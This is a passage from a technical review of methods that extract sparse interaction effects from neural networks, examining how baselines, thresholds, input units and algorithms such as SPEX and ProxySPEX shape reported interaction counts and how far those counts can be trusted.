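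Using a learned baseline to define an input's absence therefore assumes the conclusion. The risk that it creates false sparsity is less worrying, as long as the baseline can't become nearly identical to the input. With one baseline value for each of ten units, the researcher can adjust only ten numbers, which would not normally be enough to make most of the 1,024 effects vanish. A short list of interactions under a learned baseline is still some evidence of simplicity, but researchers should report it next to the count for an ordinary baseline.

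### Inputs that never occur

A more basic objection is that masked inputs lie outside the training distribution. Masking every subset of a ten-unit input gives 1,024 outputs, only one of them from the original input. Training may have constrained the other 1,023 outputs very little, so the interactions could mostly describe how the network responds to masked inputs.

The objection applies more strongly to some interactions than to others. The AND effect of a single unit compares an input with nine of its ten units masked to one with all ten masked. Low-order AND effects are therefore computed entirely from the most damaged inputs, while low-order OR effects are computed from nearly intact ones, because their formula starts from the full input. In the SQuAD experiments, some words were never masked, which also limited the damage.

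Researchers who use Shapley values have long debated how to replace masked units. *Interventional* replacement draws values from the dataset regardless of the remaining units. *Conditional*, or on-manifold, replacement draws only values that fit with the remaining units, so the completed input looks realistic.

Suppose that two columns in a table always hold the same value, which is 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half. Network A returns the first column. Network B does the same but adds 10 whenever the columns disagree, which never happens in real data. These are the AND effects for a row in which both columns are 1:

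| Set of units | Network A, interventional | Network B, interventional | Either network, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| First column | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Second column | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |

Interventional replacement correctly shows that network A ignores the second column, but its largest effects for network B come from input combinations that never occur. Conditional replacement removes those effects, but it attributes an effect to the second column in both networks, because knowing one column reveals the other. It also produces a pairwise interaction for network A that comes from the data, since the network only copies a single number.

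The two methods suit different purposes. Interventional replacement is better for finding out what the network computes, because it can distinguish networks A and B, while conditional replacement is better for finding out which information predicts the output on realistic inputs. Conditional replacement also needs a second model to generate the missing values, and Ren, Zhou and colleagues note that this involves a trade-off between computation and accuracy. With text, the second model may also restore the masked word if the surrounding words make it obvious.

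### Should networks cope with missing parts?

Ren, Zhou and colleagues reply that a baseline that looks unnatural to people doesn't necessarily trigger unusual patterns in the network, so we should check its effect on the interactions. In their experiment, the average absolute interaction effect was 5.53 for a normal image and 0.23 for white noise, so an input can be far from the training data without producing strong interactions. But unlike white noise, a half-masked photograph contains recognisable fragments of real objects next to artificial edges, and the fragments and edges may well interact.

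Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that networks in real applications often have to classify partly hidden objects, and that a well-trained network should become more confident as more of the input becomes visible. This is convincing for photographs, where a tree may hide half a car, but less so for text. People leave words out, but they don't replace "not" with a vector that represents a missing word.

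Their language-model results give the reply some support, since in most passages the average output never fell as words returned. Checking for a fall would catch network B, whose average output under interventional replacement goes from 0.5 with no columns kept to 5.75 with one and back down to 1 with both. But it would miss a network that computes 11 times the first column minus 10 times the second, which also returns the first column on every real row. That network's interventional effects are 5.5 and −5, but its averages rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.75 to 1 because its large, opposite responses to unrealistic inputs cancel out.

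## How do the threshold and the choice of input units set the count?

After choosing a baseline, researchers have to decide how large an effect must be to count as salient and which pieces of the input to treat as units. Either choice can greatly change the number of salient interactions, even when the network stays the same.

### Where to draw the line

Both Ren, Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues count an effect as salient if its absolute size exceeds 5% of the largest effect on the same input. A relative threshold makes it easier to compare networks, because multiplying every output by ten leaves the count unchanged. But it also makes the count depend heavily on the single largest effect.

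Suppose one unit has an effect of 10 and each of twenty other units has an effect of 0.4. The threshold is 0.5, so the count is one, although the twenty small effects add up to 8. If the largest effect were 7 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.35 and the count would be 21. Here is the original example under several rules:

| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Above 5% of the largest effect (0.5) | 1 |
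| Above 2% of the largest effect (0.2) | 21 |
| Above 2% of the output change from fully masked to full input (0.36) | 21 |
| The ten strongest effects | 10 |
| Shortest list with R² of at least 0.95, plus a constant | 1 |
| Shortest list with R² of at least 0.99, plus a constant | 15 |
| Shortest list with an error of at most 0.36 on every masked input, plus a constant | 20 |

With the constant included, the largest effect alone reaches an R² of 0.97, because R² depends on squared effects and small ones barely affect it. The constant stands in for the average contribution of the missing effects, and without it R² would be 0.35. Even with the constant, the list predicts 14 for the full input, but the true output is 18.

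Zhang and colleagues use the same cut-off for every input to a model, 2% of the average output change. An input with weak effects can therefore have no salient interactions, whereas the 5% rule always gives at least one if any effect is nonzero. The extraction error stays within this 2% for the complete list, but it can grow much larger once they drop the effects below the cut-off. If the twenty small effects were 0.3 each instead of 0.4, the output change would be 16 and 2% of it would be 0.32. The rule would drop all twenty, although they add up to 6.

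The researcher chooses the length of a list of the top 50 or 100 effects, so the list is evidence of sparsity only together with a good measure of fit. Chen and colleagues plot a "matching precision" for different list lengths, but its formula, as printed, compares the sum of the *absolute* effects with the output change on the full input. For "not very good", the exact list of effects is 2, −3 and 1. Their absolute values total 6 and the output change is 0, so a perfect match scores 0.5.

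The threshold can also differ within a paper. Ren, Gao and colleagues used 5% for their language models but 10% for a small network trained on TV-news data. They report an average of 54 salient effects for the small network alongside averages of 29 to 51 for the language models. At 5%, the small network's count would have been the same or higher.

### Is there a natural gap?

The exact threshold would hardly matter if effects were either large or zero. Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that this is roughly the case. An AND effect is calculated by adding and subtracting many of the network's outputs, and they expect these terms to cancel completely when the network has no AND relation among the units. They consider it unrealistic for training to produce many tiny, nonzero effects.

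This would be true of a network that added up a few logical rules, but smooth functions can easily produce tiny effects. In the previous section, for example, multiplying three inputs with a baseline of 0.9 gave effects of 0.081, 0.009 and 0.001. Ren, Gao and colleagues report that the effects below their threshold shrink roughly exponentially, which is a gradual decline rather than a gap.

If effect sizes declined exponentially down the whole sorted list, the count would change only modestly with the threshold. Such a list with 30 effects above 5% of the largest would have 23 above 10% and 46 above 1%. If the effects instead shrank in proportion to 1/rank, lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% would raise the count from about 20 to 100. The sorted curve is therefore more informative than the count at any one threshold.

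### Noise grows with order

An AND effect of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. If each output has an independent error with variance s², the variances add even where the outputs are subtracted, so the error in the effect has variance 2^k·s², as Chen and colleagues prove. Its standard deviation is 2^(k/2)·s, which is 2s for a pair and 32s at order 10.

A network normally returns the same output for the same masked input, so "noise" here means small irregularities in the output from one masked input to the next. If similar masked inputs have similar irregularities, much of the error cancels, and the formula overstates the problem.

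Still, a small amount of noise can greatly inflate the count. Suppose there are ten units and the only real AND effect has size 1. If s is 0.01, noise alone would push about 380 other AND effects past the 5% threshold on average. If s is 0.001, the average falls below one.

Ren, Gao and colleagues' results show signs of a problem at order 10. They report the average number of salient AND effects with and without that order, apparently for the same passages:

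| Model | All orders | Without order 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29.06 | 28.73 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.71 | 50.53 | 0.18 |
| Aquila-7B | 30.16 | 30.13 | 0.03 |

If the passages and thresholds were the same, the one set containing all ten words was salient in about 33% of the passages for OPT, 18% for LLaMA and 3% for Aquila. For OPT, this is more than ten times the rate for an average set. Noise could explain this high rate, but so could OR effects, because these counts use only AND effects and an OR among ten words creates an AND effect of order 10.

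### Error terms can remove real effects

These counts already include the error term described earlier, which can adjust each output by up to 4% of the total output change. Chen and colleagues allow 2%. The extraction procedure sets these adjustments to minimize the total absolute effect, and it cannot distinguish a meaningless irregularity from a real but small interaction.

High-order effects are especially easy to remove. An AND effect of all the units changes the output only when no unit is masked. Suppose we add such an effect, of size 0.6, to the example with one effect of 10 and twenty of 0.4. It exceeds the 5% threshold of 0.5. But the total output change is now 18.6, so a 4% cap allows adjustments of up to 0.74, and the procedure can delete the effect by adjusting only the output for the original input.

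Chen and colleagues checked whether the interactions still matched the original outputs of two BERT models after the error terms were removed. They found a good match, but the method guarantees one, because the complete list of interactions matches the adjusted outputs exactly, and those differ from the original outputs by at most the 2% cap. A more useful check would be to repeat the extraction with several caps, including zero, and report the salient effects at each order.

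Noise affects the coefficients more evenly in the Fourier basis. Its parities are *orthonormal*, meaning they are uncorrelated across all masked inputs and have the same scale. With ten units, each coefficient is an average of 1,024 outputs, each with a plus or minus sign, so its error has variance s²/1,024 at every degree.

The Fourier basis makes low-order effects much easier to distinguish from error, but a single high-order AND effect is just as hard to distinguish as in the AND basis. When s is 0.01, a pairwise AND effect of 1 is 50 times its error in the AND basis. In the Fourier basis, it contributes 0.25 to each of four coefficients, which is 800 times their error. An order-10 effect of 1 contributes about 0.001 to each of 1,024 coefficients, which is roughly three times their error, as in the AND basis.

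### What happens when we merge units

Suppose we divide the units into groups and mask each group as a whole. The AND interaction of a set of groups is then the sum of all the original interactions whose units all come from those groups, with at least one unit from each group.

The output on a masked input is the sum of the effects whose units are all present. An original effect is active exactly when all the groups it touches are present, so effects that touch the same groups always switch on together, and their sum behaves as one AND effect of those groups. Only one set of AND effects reproduces a given set of outputs, so these sums must be the new interactions.

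In "not very good", the original effects were 2 for "good", −3 for "not, good" and 1 for "very, good". If "very good" is a single unit, its effect is 2 + 1 = 3. Its interaction with "not" is −3, because "not, good" is the only original effect that includes words from both units. This leaves two effects instead of three. If "not very" is the single unit instead, "good" keeps its effect of 2, and the interaction between the two is −3 + 1 = −2. If the two pairwise effects had been −3 and 3, they would have cancelled, leaving no interaction.

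Merging units never raises the order of an effect, because an effect can't touch more groups than it has units. Using whole phrases or sentences as units therefore makes a network look simpler in this sense. The number of nonzero effects can't rise either, since each original effect is added into exactly one merged effect. But the share of possible effects that are nonzero can rise, as it does in the example, from three out of eight to two out of four.

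The number of *salient* effects can also rise when coarser units combine effects that were each below the threshold. Merging the twenty units with effects of 0.4 into ten pairs gives each pair an effect of 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the count goes from 1 to 11.

The same rule applies to OR effects, as long as the split between AND and OR stays fixed. Fourier coefficients follow a different rule, which comes from a more general formula in Kang, Butler and colleagues. We add the coefficients of all sets that have an odd number of units in each chosen group and an even number in every other group. A Fourier term that includes two words from the same group therefore becomes part of the constant or of a lower-degree term.

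### What counts as one unit?

Published studies use very different units, even for similar inputs:

| Study | Input | Unit | Which units they mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Film reviews | Token | Up to ten with clear meaning, at random |
| Ren, Gao and colleagues | SQuAD passages | Word | Ten meaningful words |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prompts | Word or phrase | Ten picked by hand |
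| Kang, Butler and colleagues | Film reviews | Word | All words |
| Kang, Butler and colleagues | Articles for answering a question | Sentence | All sentences |
| Chen and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 3 × 3-pixel patch | Eight on the digit |
| Zhang and colleagues | Motorbike scans | Labelled part | All nine parts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Photographs | Block of early-layer features | Ten most active of 25 |

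Under the merging rule, an interaction between "not" and "good" has order 2 if the units are words, but becomes part of a single-unit effect if the units are sentences. So the claim that most interactions involve at most three units is much weaker for sentences than for words. The choice between tokens and words also matters, because a rare word may consist of several tokens. Chen and colleagues mask all of a word's tokens together in SQuAD passages.

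Using hand-labelled parts as the input units reduces their number much further, from 2,500 points to nine parts in each motorbike scan. The network may need complicated interactions between points to recognise a wheel, but these all become part of one effect for the wheel. The short list describes how the wheel combines with other parts, but not how the network recognises it.

Feature blocks are harder to interpret. In the image classifiers, each position in an early layer combines information from several nearby pixels. Masking a block hides this combined information, but neighbouring blocks may still contain some information about the same pixels. The boundaries between units are therefore less clear than they look on a 5 × 5 grid.

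### How preselection changes the count

Most of these studies mask only selected units. Like merging, this adds some of the original effects together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their interactions describe only the selected units, not everything the network does with the sentence.

The selection of input units also affects how sparse a count looks. If a unit never changes the output, every AND effect that includes it is zero. Suppose five of the ten selected words never change the output. Then at most 32 of the 1,024 effects can be nonzero, however complicated the relation among the other five words. A count of 30 would look sparse, at about 3% of the possible effects, even though almost every combination of the relevant words has an effect.

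Picking words at random should include more irrelevant units than picking the most active image blocks. Ren, Gao and colleagues mention that one could instead choose the units with large Shapley values, but this can miss units that interact strongly. If a word has an effect of 1 by itself and an effect of −2 together with another word, the two words share the −2 equally, so the first word's Shapley value is 1 − 1 = 0.

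### Experiments with different units

Ren, Gao and colleagues studied a network that separates handwritten 3s from other digits. When they enlarged the image patches used as input units from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels, the sorted curves of effects showed no clear change in sparsity.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment covers a simple task, and the number of patches seems to have stayed about the same. Many of the added pixels were probably black background. Chen and colleagues mask digits with zeros, following the same earlier work. If Ren, Gao and colleagues did too, masking those black pixels did not change the image.

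Chen and colleagues tested whether the close match between salient interactions and model outputs depends on preselecting tokens. They treated every token as a unit in film reviews of exactly 15 tokens, which gives 32,768 masked inputs per review. The salient interactions still matched BERT's outputs closely, so the match doesn't require leaving some tokens permanently unmasked, at least for short reviews. They show the match in a plot, from which we can't tell how the count changed compared with ten selected tokens.

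To test two conditions in their theory, Zhang and colleagues merged each photograph's 25 feature blocks into 12 pairs and one single block. These 13 units covered the whole grid and needed 8,192 masked inputs per photograph. The researchers used them only to check how the average output changes as masked units are restored. If they had also counted interactions among the 13 units, they would have shown how much their usual selection of ten blocks affects sparsity.

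### What a reported count should include

A count is comparable with another only if both papers state at least the following:

- The number of units, what each unit is, how the researchers chose them and what stayed in place. The number of units with any appreciable effect would also reveal whether irrelevant units account for the sparsity.
- The output they measured, such as log-odds, and the baseline.
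- Whether the list contains AND effects, OR effects or Fourier coefficients, which orders it covers and how they split the output if they used more than one type.
- The largest adjustment they allowed to any output, and the count without adjustments.
- The threshold, both as a rule and as a number on the output scale, and whether the constant can set it. Ren, Gao and colleagues subtract the fully masked output first, but Chen and colleagues define it as the effect of the empty set, so under a literal reading of their formula it could be the largest effect.
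- The median count and its spread across inputs, with any exclusions, and the sorted curve or counts at several thresholds.
- The R² of the counted list itself on the unadjusted outputs, whether they refitted the effects or added a constant, and the error on the original, unmasked input.

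## Are language models sparse over hundreds of input tokens?

A text of 100 words has 2^100 masked versions, or about 10^30. A computer that ran the network a million times per second would need 40 quadrillion years to process them all. The ten-word studies avoid this problem by leaving most of the text in place. Treating every word as a unit means inferring the interactions from a tiny sample of masks, which requires some assumption about what the interactions look like.

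One option is to assume that each interaction involves only a few words, list all the possible interactions and estimate their sizes by regression. The list soon gets too long, because 400 words form 79,800 pairs and 10.6 million triples. SPEX, an algorithm published by Kang and colleagues in 2025, avoids the list by also assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large.

### How SPEX searches

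For a text of 400 words, SPEX works roughly like this:

1. Draw eight random sets, each with about half of the words. Each set acts as a switch that hides its visible words and reveals its hidden ones. Eight switches have 256 combined settings, which gives 256 masks.
2. Run the network on these masks and compute 256 Fourier coefficients, treating the switches as the units. Each result is the sum of an enormous number of the text's true coefficients, because so few masks can't tell them apart. If only a few true coefficients are large, many of the sums will contain just one of them.
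3. Repeat the runs with an extra set of words switched in every mask. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if an odd number of its words are in the extra set. With 45 extra sets, each coefficient leaves a pattern of 45 signs. SPEX reads the pattern with an error-correcting code, a method for recovering a message when some of its bits are wrong, and so finds out which words the coefficient belongs to.
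4. Subtract each coefficient from the other sums that contain it, and continue until no more turn up. Two more draws of eight switches help to separate coefficients that landed in the same sum.

The whole search takes 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 runs of the network.

SPEX would return a short list of low-degree interactions for any network. There are 768 sums and each can yield at most one coefficient, so the list can have at most 768 entries. The code can correct five errors, and each word in an interaction uses up one of them, so an interaction is limited to about five words. Kang and colleagues chose this limit because most of the large coefficients they saw had a degree below five. The evidence that a network is itself sparse and low-degree is how well the list predicts the network's output on masks that the search did not use.

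### Three tests on longer texts

The first test, *Sentiment*, uses 160 film reviews. Its output is the score that DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier, gives the positive class. The other two tests each use 100 examples from a question-answering dataset. HotpotQA questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the units are the sentences of those articles. DROP questions involve adding, counting or sorting facts from a passage, and the units are its words. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compressed to 8-bit weights, answered both sets of questions. Kang and colleagues replaced masked units with an "unknown word" token, left the question visible and measured how probable the model's original answer remained.

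The table compares SPEX with the better of two additive methods, which give each unit one score and ignore interactions.

| Test | Units in the text | Coefficients found by SPEX | R² of SPEX | R² of the best additive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (words) | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| | 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| | 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| | 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
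| DROP (words) | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| | 128–255 | 59 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| | 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| | 16–31 | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

These results are signs of simplicity. About 100 coefficients predict three-quarters of the variance in the model's output across masks for reviews of 256 to 511 words. If the outputs on different masks were unrelated, no list of coefficients learned from 35,000 of them could predict the rest, and R² would be about zero.

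But the fit gets worse as reviews get longer, with SPEX's R² on Sentiment falling from 1.00 to 0.71. On the two question-answering tests, the lists leave between 13% and 52% of the variance unexplained. SPEX does keep its advantage over additive methods, but *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and says that it keeps its high faithfulness as inputs grow to thousands of units.

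The advantage also varies a lot. Interactions raise R² most for short HotpotQA inputs, from 0.38 to 0.87, which makes sense because the answer depends on combining sentences. For DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, they raise it by only 0.04. A complete pairwise model is feasible for texts with 32 to 63 units, and it does about as well as SPEX: 0.90 against 0.93 on Sentiment, 0.53 against 0.58 on DROP and 0.59 against 0.57 on HotpotQA. SPEX needs far fewer terms, but single units and pairs seem able to account for most of what it explains at this length.

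The missing variance could come from many small coefficients, from some of high degree, or from large ones that SPEX could have found but missed. The lists get shorter as the texts get longer, which suggests that they are incomplete, since longer texts have more words that could interact.

On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, which have at most 14 sentences, SPEX reaches an R² of only 0.87. A lack of data is unlikely to be the reason, because SPEX's budget exceeds the number of possible masks. A regression on all interactions of up to four sentences reaches only 0.84, which suggests that roughly a sixth of the variance comes from interactions among five or more sentences. The same regression reaches 1.00 on the shortest film reviews. The sentiment classifier therefore looks low-degree on short texts, while the language model answering questions looks only partly so.

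The results for the longest reviews also need some caution, because DistilBERT normally reads no more than 512 tokens. If Kang and colleagues cut longer reviews to fit, most of the words in a 1,500-word review had no influence on the output, and the test involved far fewer than 1,500 interacting units.

### A tiny share of an enormous number

Kang and colleagues also report that only about 10^-100 percent of the coefficients in their lists are nonzero. This figure mostly reflects the size of 2^n rather than sparsity in the network. A 400-word text has about 2.6 × 10^120 possible coefficients, so a list of 100 is 4 × 10^-119 of the total, and even a list of a million is only 4 × 10^-115. SPEX can return at most 768 coefficients, so its share is tiny for any long text, whatever the network does.

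On the shortest reviews, which have 8 to 15 words, the share averaged 37%. These inputs are closest in size to those in the ten-unit experiments, and SPEX's lists for them are hardly sparse. Many of the coefficients may be very small, though, since the count includes every one SPEX found.

For reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX finds about 100 coefficients, so most words don't get a coefficient of their own. An additive model, which gives every word a score, has several times as many coefficients and predicts the language model's output less well.

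### Do the interactions pick out the right sentences?

HotpotQA comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions on each input and calculated what fraction of each interaction's sentences were labelled. SPEX scored higher at every number of training masks than two methods that fit every interaction of up to three sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of the three labelled sentences.

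This is good evidence that the lists reflect the text the model relies on rather than quirks of the masking, but it is weaker evidence about interactions. A coefficient for one labelled sentence receives the full score, so a method could do well by identifying the right sentences without identifying how they combine. The comparison also leaves out additive methods, so it doesn't show how much of the score depends on interactions.

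### Boosted trees and nested interactions

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. ProxySPEX, the 2025 successor by Butler and colleagues, replaces the structured search with *gradient-boosted trees*, a sequence of decision trees each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The trees learn to predict the network's output from which units are visible, and a formula then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients.

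On film reviews and image-caption pairs, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth as many network runs. This is also evidence about the networks, because the boosted trees it uses learn some functions much more easily than others. A tree splits on one word at a time, so it can quickly find an interaction between two words if one of them matters by itself, but it may never find an interaction whose members have no visible effect alone. In a simulation with ten random interactions of five units each and no smaller ones, the boosted trees did badly.

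Butler and colleagues therefore looked for nesting directly. They ran SPEX on 20 inputs from each of the two tasks until its surrogate reached an R² above 0.9, and ranked the coefficients by size. For each set at the top of the ranking, they checked how many of the subsets with one unit removed were also at the top. On average, more than 80% were. SPEX doesn't search for nested sets, so its procedure did not create this pattern.

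Still, the 80% is easier to reach than it sounds. The only direct subset of a single word is the empty set, whose coefficient is the average output, so all single words pass if the average is on the list. A list with the average, 80 single words and 19 pairs would score 81% even if no word from any pair appeared by itself. A second measure rules out this example, because Butler and colleagues found that nearly all of the listed sets could be built up one unit at a time without leaving the list. Under the strictest measure, which requires every subset to be listed, the share was still high but fell as the list grew.

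The choice of basis matters here too. Suppose a network has a single AND effect of size 8 among three words and no other effects. Its Fourier expansion has eight coefficients of size 1, one for every subset of the three words. The network passes all three tests perfectly, although none of the smaller sets has an AND effect. So nesting among Fourier coefficients means the network behaves more like a combination of ANDs and ORs than a parity function, but it doesn't show that the parts of an important phrase matter separately.

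The inputs were also favourable. SPEX averaged an R² of 0.76 on reviews of this length with its usual number of masks, so reaching 0.9 required either many more masks or easier reviews. The models in both tasks, DistilBERT and CLIP (which matches images to captions), don't generate text, so we can't tell from this measurement whether Llama's interactions are nested when it answers questions.

On the same two tasks, Butler and colleagues also found that the top 200 coefficients were about as faithful as the complete boosted-tree model, which can have hundreds of thousands. This shows that the trees can be compressed, but if the trees are a poor copy of the network, the 200 coefficients will be too. Cross-validation chose between tree depths of three, five and no limit. Many of the trees could represent only small interactions, since a tree of depth three can't produce a coefficient with more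 than three units.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) are more critical of the shortening. They say it reduces accuracy, and that even without it, ProxySPEX would return the trees' interactions instead of the network's. Their method, ProxySHAP, reads interactions directly from the trees and can add a correction for the difference between trees and network. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets.

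The two findings are compatible. Thies and colleagues measure errors in Shapley interactions, each of which adds up many Fourier coefficients, so omitting thousands of small ones can matter. These omissions barely affect R², because it depends on the coefficients' squares. Unfortunately, the correction doesn't scale, because it needs many more than n^(k−1) runs for interactions of up to k of the n units. For triples among 400 words, that is many more than 160,000 runs.

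### What random masks leave out

All the R² values above come from masks that keep each unit with probability one half, so a mask on a 400-word text keeps 200 words, give or take about 10.

This damages sentences badly. A particular 20-word sentence survives intact in about one mask in a million. If a text consists of 20 such sentences, all 35,328 masks together will contain fewer than one intact sentence on average. The Sentiment and DROP tests on long texts therefore measure how a model responds to scattered words. A model could plausibly rely on individual keywords when the grammar is lost, which would make it look more additive than it is on normal text. The HotpotQA test is better because it masks whole sentences, so the remaining ones stay readable, and three given sentences survive together in one mask out of eight.

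Random masking also makes large high-order effects look small. An AND effect of ten words is active in one mask in 1,024. If its size is 10, it adds 10² × (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024), or about 0.1, to the variance of the output. A single word with an effect of 1 is active half the time and adds 0.25. The single word adds more than twice as much variance, even though its effect on the original text is a tenth as large.

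Suppose a network adds up twenty single-word effects of size 1 and one ten-word AND effect of size 10. The total variance is 5.1, and the single words account for 5 of it. An additive model that misses the AND effect completely has an R² of 0.98. On the original text, it predicts about 20 when the true output is 30. A high R² on a long text is therefore good evidence that the model isn't missing many large low-order effects, but very little evidence about whether the full text triggers a large high-order effect.

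AND effects of many words would be easier to detect with the masks that Thies and colleagues use. They first choose how many units to keep, with every number equally likely, and then choose which ones. With 400 words, about 5% of the masks hide 20 words or fewer. An AND effect of ten words is active in one mask out of eleven, and if it changes the output by 10, its variance is 8.3 instead of 0.1. Reporting R² under both kinds of masks, along with the error on the unmasked text, would show whether a list misses such effects.

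The Berkeley group has one test that starts from the intact text. The researchers use each list to choose a few units to hide, aiming to change the output as much as possible. On long inputs, hiding the units chosen by SPEX changed the output more than hiding those chosen by additive methods. Butler and colleagues report a similar advantage of over 20% for ProxySPEX. Interactions therefore matter near the original text too. But a list can do well on this test by identifying influential units, even if it predicts the new output badly.

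A case study with GPT-4o mini tested an interaction by replacing words instead of masking them. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track and there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words: the two instances of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". In their 2026 summary, Butler and colleagues add that replacing all four with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero, while replacing only "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference.

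This check is useful because the edited prompts are ordinary English, but it doesn't quite confirm the interaction. If the four words formed an AND effect and a synonym counted as absence, replacing "trolley" alone would already have removed the effect. Perhaps the remaining words were enough to evoke the familiar dilemma, which would be closer to an OR effect. The summary doesn't include results for replacing only "pulling" and "lever", or four unrelated words, so we can't tell whether all four were needed.

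### Which models and answers have researchers tested?

The evidence on long inputs comes from a small group of models:

| Model | Input | Output | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Film reviews | Score for the positive class | 160 for SPEX, 20 for ProxySPEX |
| Llama, 3 or 8 billion parameters | HotpotQA and DROP | Probability of the original short answer | 100 per dataset for SPEX, 50 for ProxySPEX |
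| CLIP | Images with captions, 60–85 units | Matching loss | 50 for ProxySPEX |
| GPT-4o mini | One puzzle | "True" against "False" | 1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | One image in 48 patches | Probability of the original description | 1 |

*ProxySPEX* names 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama in its main text but the 3-billion version used for SPEX in its appendix, so the model's size is uncertain. Either way, none of these studies measured faithfulness over hundreds of words on a model as large as those companies now sell access to. GPT-4o mini is the only commercial model on the list, and one prompt is not enough to estimate how often its interactions are sparse.

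The experiments also measure only a narrow part of the model's output. On the question-answering tasks, the researchers ask the model to keep its answer as short as possible, then score that fixed answer on every masked prompt. This gives them a single number to explain, but it doesn't measure what the model would say instead. If hiding one sentence makes the model name a different city and hiding another makes it say it doesn't know, both can lower the original answer's score by the same amount. The score can also fall when the model switches to a correct paraphrase of the original answer.

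Scoring a fixed text removes most of the decisions a model would make in writing a longer answer. To score the tenth word, the researcher supplies the first nine, so the model doesn't choose them. The usual score, log-perplexity, is an average over tokens, so in a 500-token answer, the one token that determines the conclusion gets 1/500 of the weight. A short list of interactions could reproduce this score well without explaining why the model reached its conclusion.

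Work from 2026 has improved the algorithms more than it has added to the evidence. Thies and colleagues show that ProxySHAP can handle over 1,000 units, but they need a known correct answer to measure its error. For inputs of up to 25 units, they compute that answer by running every mask. For larger inputs, they use functions with a computable answer, such as tree models for tabular data. Those tests measure how well the estimator works but don't establish whether a large language model is sparse. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of fine-tuning, acknowledge that exact extraction still takes a lot of computation and say that a small set of important input variables is often enough for their purpose. Limiting the analysis to such a set raises the same preselection problem as in the ten-word studies.

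None of this work covers long reasoning, where a model writes thousands of tokens before it answers. Studying it would take a lot of computation, but not a prohibitive amount. ProxySPEX uses at least about 6,900 runs for a 400-word prompt. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens in each run, explaining one prompt would take about 35 million tokens, or more if answers varied enough between runs that each masked prompt had to be run several times.

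## Do independently trained networks share the same interactions?

Agreement between independently trained networks could show that a particular interaction matters outside a single network. The match between interactions and a network's outputs can't show this, because it holds by algebra. Two networks with different architectures and initial weights share no neurons, and the formulas don't force their lists of interactions to agree. If both lists contain "not, good" for the same sentence, that interaction probably reflects something about the language or the task. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, similarly argue that effects representing real knowledge should appear in any network that learns the task.

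Two networks have similar lists of AND effects to the extent that they respond similarly to masked inputs. Training mostly optimizes networks for correct answers on intact inputs, so agreement on masked inputs is informative. Lists that also contain OR effects depend on how the procedure splits the output between AND and OR effects, so before comparing two networks, we should check that the procedure gives the same list when run twice on one network.

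### Two runs on one network

The 21% overlap between two extractions from one BERT model, mentioned earlier, is the highest of four results that Chen and colleagues report. They compared the 100 strongest AND effects from each run, and did the same for OR:

| Model | Overlap of AND effects | Overlap of OR effects |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

Ten input units have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so two random lists of 100 would overlap by about 10%. The AND lists for BERT-base overlap only slightly more than that.

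The toy function that Chen and colleagues describe in two ways has five inputs that are each 0 or 1:

f = (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) + (x₂ AND x₃) + (x₃ AND x₄) + (x₄ OR x₅).

Since x₄ OR x₅ equals x₄ + x₅ − (x₄ AND x₅), we can replace the OR effect with three AND effects. The total absolute effect is 4 for the mixed description and 6 for the AND-only one, so the extraction would correctly select the mixed description here.

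In other cases, two descriptions tie exactly. Suppose "great" and "fun" each add 1 to a review's score. We can list two single-word effects of 1, or an AND effect of 1 and an OR effect of 1 for the pair. Either way, one word gives 1, both give 2, and the total absolute effect is 2. That total gives no basis for choosing the additive description, even though the network adds two numbers. A single-word effect can also go on either the AND list or the OR list, because "all words are present" and "at least one word is present" mean the same thing when there is only one word.

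Chen and colleagues attribute the different lists to local minima with similar totals. But the total is a convex function of the numbers that define the split, so every local minimum is a global one. The two runs must therefore have found tied solutions or stopped before reaching the minimum. The problem has only a few thousand variables, so a standard linear-programming solver could find the minimum, and comparing it with the two runs' totals would show which happened.

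The overlap is also low partly because the lists are long. Many inputs have fewer than 100 salient effects, so their top 100 includes weak effects whose ranks change easily. List length can't fully explain the low overlap, because Chen and colleagues show an example in which even the five strongest effects changed between runs.

### Extracting two lists together

They address this by extracting interactions from several networks at once. For each set of units, the new objective penalises only the largest absolute effect across the networks. If a pair has an effect of 3 in one network and 2 in another, the penalty is 3. If the two effects belong to different pairs, the penalties add up to 5. The total penalty is therefore lower for splits that put the networks' effects on the same sets.

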